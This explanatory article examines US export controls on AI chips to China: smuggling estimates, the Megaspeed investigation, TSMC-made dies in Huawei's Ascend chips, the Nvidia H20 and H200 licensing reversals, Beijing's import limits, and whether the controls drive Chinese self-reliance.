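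New companies sometimes took the place of blacklisted ones. Former executives of Sugon, a Chinese computer maker on the Entity List, founded Nettrix, which became one of China's largest makers of AI servers within six months. Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft could do business with Nettrix without breaking American law, as Tom's Hardware noted in its summary of the investigation.

Vendors have reason to exaggerate, and some of the chips may have been refurbished older ones. But in an interview for Marketplace's *Inside China's "superchip" black market* (2024), Swanson said experts thought such advanced products would be very difficult to counterfeit on this scale. She also said the "vast majority" of the chips Nvidia had sent to China served non-military purposes, such as social media feeds and advertising.

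Swanson and Fu wrote that the United States had controlled chip exports "with some success", and the prices support that claim. The $103 million order came to about $50,000 a chip. Epoch AI puts the manufacturer's price for the same chips at roughly half that. The ban seems to have doubled the chips' cost, though it did not keep them out of China.

Estimates of the whole smuggling trade are much less certain than the individual cases. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China compute equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of the country's total compute. Epoch AI combined an estimate based on chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains with one based on sales inside China. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. The sales estimate draws partly on Swanson and Fu's reporting,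 so it does not independently confirm that reporting.

Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly 90% of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of a $2.5 billion scheme to send its servers to China. He has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026), and prosecutors have not charged the company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The total could fall a lot if either allegation fails.

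Trade statistics provide a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by this much.

C4ADS (2026) found documents showing 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, and the purchase of 56 restricted chips by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. These numbers are far smaller than Epoch AI's. They show that the trade continues, but C4ADS says they almost certainly understate its size because they leave out any shipment whose papers don't mention the chips.

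### Megaspeed and the data centres abroad

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, explains that Megaspeed installed servers in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

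American officials suspect that Megaspeed also sent chips to China itself. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the government's request, it could not find about 50,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Bloomberg found that the company then imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Megaspeed also had another supplier, so the later imports do not prove that Nvidia kept selling to it. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed.

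On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access, effective immediately. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

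The rule could matter more than another crackdown on smugglers. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute, and much of the renting was legal until now. But the Bureau will have to check what data centre operators in several countries report about their customers, and its budget was only about $200 million when Swanson described it in 2024.

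## Do the controls push China to make its own AI chips?

If Washington closes the routes through smugglers and foreign data centres, Chinese developers will have fewer American chips and more reason to buy Huawei's. Critics think the controls have had this effect from the start. Supporters of the controls answer each step of this self-reliance argument with a version of the delay argument.

| Step | Self-reliance argument | Delay argument |
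|---|---|---|
| Controls remove foreign suppliers | Companies that preferred Nvidia or TSMC must look for a supplier at home | Beijing already wanted to replace foreign suppliers and would have shut them out once Chinese ones were good enough |
| Buyers and the state pay for Chinese chips | Chinese chipmakers gain customers they could not have won from Nvidia | Beijing was already spending heavily, and money cannot buy the machines that the controls block |
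| Chinese chips improve | Engineers find and fix faults because real customers use their chips | They improve more slowly than they would with EUV machines or TSMC's factories, and Nvidia improves too |
| America loses | US companies lose money for research, and Washington loses influence over China | Lost sales are an acceptable price for a lead in AI |

Chip companies argued early on that the controls would push China toward self-reliance. Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, warned in January 2023 that American rules would encourage Chinese companies to build their own lithography machines, according to Fortune (2023). *Backfire*, an October 2025 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the argument at greater length. ITIF estimates that American companies lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and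 2024. Huawei meanwhile wrote its own operating system, which now has nearly a billion users, and says it had replaced more than 13,000 components by 2023.

Those losses follow mainly from the measures against Huawei in 2019 and 2020, so they are weak evidence about the 2022 rules on AI chips. Some of ITIF's other figures support the delay argument. The share of the world market for phone processors held by Huawei's chip design subsidiary fell from 16 per cent in mid-2020 to zero two years later, and was 4 per cent in early 2025.

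ITIF also says that Huawei began preparing for American restrictions as early as 2012, seven years before it was added to the Entity List. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance, and that Beijing restricts foreign companies' access to its market as Chinese ones become more capable. But money alone does not make companies want Chinese chips, and Chinese internet companies had been buying Nvidia's because they were better. The controls are therefore more likely to have changed what those companies bought than what Beijing planned.

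### Who made the Ascend chips?

Huawei's Ascend chips are the obvious test of the self-reliance argument, which becomes much stronger if SMIC can make them in large and growing numbers. But in October 2024 it turned out that TSMC had made at least some of them.

TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, a processor that combines several pieces of silicon, known as dies. Something "didn't look right" under a powerful microscope, according to The Washington Post's *Export controls failed to keep cutting-edge AI chips from China's Huawei* (2024). A Taiwanese official told AFP that TSMC discovered on 11 October that chips it had made for another customer had ended up with Huawei (Fortune, 2024). TSMC stopped supplying that customer and informed the US government. Reuters identified the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered chips matching the one in the Ascend,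 but could not determine how the chip reached Huawei. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

The New York Times covered the affair on 29 October in *TSMC Chips Ended Up in Devices Made by China's Huawei*. Reposts carry no byline, so the article may not be Swanson's. It said the discovery raised questions about how well the controls were working and how companies like TSMC check their customers. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, went further in a committee statement, calling it "a catastrophic failure of US export control policy".

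If the controls are judged by whether they deny China advanced chips, Moolenaar had a good case, because the 2020 rule was meant to cut off exactly this supply. But the affair also damaged the argument that the controls push China toward self-reliance. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) took the teardown as a sign that China was still struggling to make enough advanced chips itself.

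In March 2025 CSIS cited government sources who said that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei through front companies. The Ascend 910C, the 910B's successor, combines two dies, so these would be enough for about 1 million chips, before losses in assembly. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. At that rate, TSMC's dies alone would last about five years.

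TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C as well, along with parts from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older type of high-bandwidth memory. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) presented this as evidence of China's reliance on foreign hardware.

An Ascend chip sold in 2024 or 2025 is thus poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do. SMIC also makes Ascend dies, but sales figures don't separate them from TSMC's. Huawei could have sold more chips each year by drawing on its stock of TSMC dies, even if SMIC's output had not grown. Sales that keep rising after the stock runs out would be much better evidence, unless someone has found another way to buy dies abroad.

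### The fight over chipmaking machines

To replace TSMC's dies, SMIC and its partners need more machines, many of them American. Swanson's *How U.S. Firms Battled a Government Crackdown*, published in December 2024, described how American toolmakers had resisted tighter rules. In spring 2024, the Biden administration was considering cutting off three Chinese companies that it had linked to Huawei. At a meeting in Washington, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research objected that the three companies were a major source of revenue. The toolmakers said they had already earned $6 billion from the Chinese companies and planned to sell them billions more.

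Officials were "stunned", Swanson wrote. They regarded the flow of American technology to Huawei as a threat to national security, and the toolmakers' $6 billion implied that a lot of equipment had already reached companies linked to it. The administration rejected the plea in the rules it issued that December. The New York Times article draws on more than a dozen current and former officials, most of them anonymous. Two government officials described what the toolmakers had said, and the companies might have described their case differently.

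American toolmakers have lost some Chinese sales since then, but China remains a large market for them. Lam earned $1.4 billion in China in the last three months of 2024, 10 per cent less than a year earlier, and China's share of its revenue fell from 40 to 31 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). In 2026 TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, put the share at about 35 per cent for Lam and 30 per cent for Applied Materials. Chinese factories would probably buy less from them if Chinese machines were equally good, so China seems further from self-reliance in machines than the critics imply.

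The US government tightened the rules again in spring 2026, ordering toolmakers to halt some shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. Hua Hong's affiliate Huali had begun developing 7-nanometre chips the year before, with help from SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei backs. The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments* says Huali planned to start with a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, far fewer than the 35,000 or so a month that SMIC could already process in 2023. But SiCarrier's role is what we would expect if the controls push China towards self-reliance, because it gives a Chinese toolmaker a Chinese customer for advanced work. TrendForce notes that Hua Hong may be able to replace the blocked machines with foreign or Chinese ones.

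### Washington lets Nvidia sell again

Washington began to relax its rules on chips while it was still restricting machines. On 22 July 2025 The Japan Times published Swanson's article "As Trump courts a more assertive Beijing, China hawks are losing out". China hawks are officials and politicians who favour a hard line towards Beijing. The article's summary says the administration had softened its measures against China and "reversed its position on technology controls" while Trump was seeking a trip there.

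The most visible reversal concerned Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from it in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), and wrote off $5.5 billion when the government restricted it in April 2025. In July the Commerce Department said it would license H20 sales. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its American rival AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from China in return for licences.

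Nvidia argues that it should be allowed to sell chips to China because the controls push China to make its own. Developers write software for the chips they use, and Nvidia's programming tools work only with its chips. A Chinese company that keeps buying from Nvidia must therefore rewrite much of its software before it can switch to Huawei's Ascend chips. If Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they do that work sooner, and Huawei can later sell both the chips and the software abroad.

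Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, also said that China's military does not rely on the company's chips. But according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), an analysis of six years of procurement records by the software platform Wirescreen suggests that the military openly tried to buy restricted American technology. These attempts suggest that the military saw an advantage in having the chips, but they don't prove that it relied on them.

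Critics objected to the sales and to how the government made the decision. Jennifer Lind, a professor at Dartmouth College, told Fortune (2025) that political whim, rather than careful calculation about Chinese military power, was driving decisions about what to ban. She called this "ruinous for a functioning export control regime". Some officials told The Wire China that the deals were not a deliberate change of strategy. They said the administration had gutted the National Security Council and other bodies that used to shape the controls, which left policy to the president. That could explain why the hawks in Swanson's article were losing.

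In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20 but not as good as the newer Blackwell chips. NewsNation's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* reported that in January the government set conditions, including an adequate supply for American buyers. The government later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

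### Beijing limits what companies may buy

The Chinese government told companies not to buy Nvidia's H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had yet to sell any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

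Beijing loosened its limits that month. Companies could apply to buy H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, and approvals might total fewer than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as the goal. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August. Each company's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

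By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval to import them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The idle chips therefore have nearly as much compute as Epoch AI's central estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

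Chinese companies want more Nvidia chips than they can get. In late October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that is legal to export, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. So H200 imports are low because Beijing limits them, not because Chinese companies are satisfied with Huawei's Ascend chips.

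Brookings gives several reasons for those limits. Washington had permitted the H20, banned it and permitted it again, so a company that built its models around the H200 could lose that chip too. Keeping Nvidia out also gives Chinese chipmakers customers. Chinese officials seem to care more about spreading useful AI through the economy than about having the best model, which makes a temporary shortage of compute easier to accept. The first reason is good evidence for the self-reliance argument, because Washington's decisions made American supply look unreliable.

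The comparison Brookings draws with payment cards supports the other side. In the early 2000s China refused to let Visa and Mastercard process domestic payments while it built its own network, UnionPay. Mastercard processed its first domestic payment there only in 2024. No American export control provoked that refusal. If Beijing sees chips the same way, it would eventually have restricted Nvidia anyway, and the controls may only have made it do so sooner.

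Beijing's limits also weaken Nvidia's case for selling. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials would approve H200s for training but wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, the work of running finished models. Chinese developers would then get American chips for the task where they most need them, while Huawei would keep the rest of the market. Tobin reported in The New York Times that some Biden-era officials feared this outcome, in which China's AI companies could rely on Nvidia's chips while Chinese chipmakers improved.

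### How far have Ascend chips come?

Chinese chipmakers could soon hold most of their home market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported in June that Huawei and a smaller Chinese designer, Cambricon, were set to dominate the market for AI servers. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said in the autumn that Ascend was outselling Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), although Huawei admitted that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect. Nvidia's chips are stuck in Hong Kong, so outselling them is better evidence of Beijing's policy than of Ascend's quality.

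Huawei's chips still lag behind Nvidia's in performance. Its Ascend 960, due in 2027, will trail Nvidia's top chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Specifications that Huawei published in September 2025 put the 960 at about 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, roughly the speed of the H200, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024. Huawei partly makes up for this by wiring very large numbers of chips together. This takes more electricity, but China generates more than twice as much as the United States.

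Training a large model on Ascend has proved harder than running one. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Ascend, but DePue's analysis of V4's weights matched them to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Brookings cites V4 as proof that Chinese companies can do without American chips, but it is good evidence that Ascend can run a leading Chinese model, not that Ascend can train one.

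ITIF and Brookings both conclude that the controls have backfired. ITIF says that the ban on the H20 boosted the Ascend 910C "almost immediately", though it dates the ban to January 2025 rather than April, when the government imposed it. It also cites reports that Huawei can replace the H20, but the H20 is so slow that this is not a demanding test. Some 910Cs contained TSMC dies, so part of the new demand was for silicon made in Taiwan.

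Brookings said in June 2026 that American companies had "exactly zero market share" in China's AI chip market and no prospect of regaining their dominance. The H200 shipments that summer made the first claim out of date, but the second may well be right. Brookings also dismisses the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as marginal, but Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips make up almost half of China's AI compute.

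Kessler's estimate of Huawei's output supports the same conclusion as Grunewald's figure. Even if all 200,000 chips had matched an H100, they would have provided only about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI's figures imply China had at the end of 2025. Kessler's agency enforces the controls, so it has an interest in a low estimate, and output may have grown a lot since. But the price of H200 servers in late 2026 suggests that supply is still well short of demand.

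Brookings accepts the delay argument's central claim, that limits on compute have left Chinese models months behind American ones. It doubts that those months matter, because most businesses care more about a model's price and ease of use than about having the best one. That is a reasonable view of the commercial market, but it does not address officials' worries about cyberattacks or weapons, where a lead of a few months could matter more.
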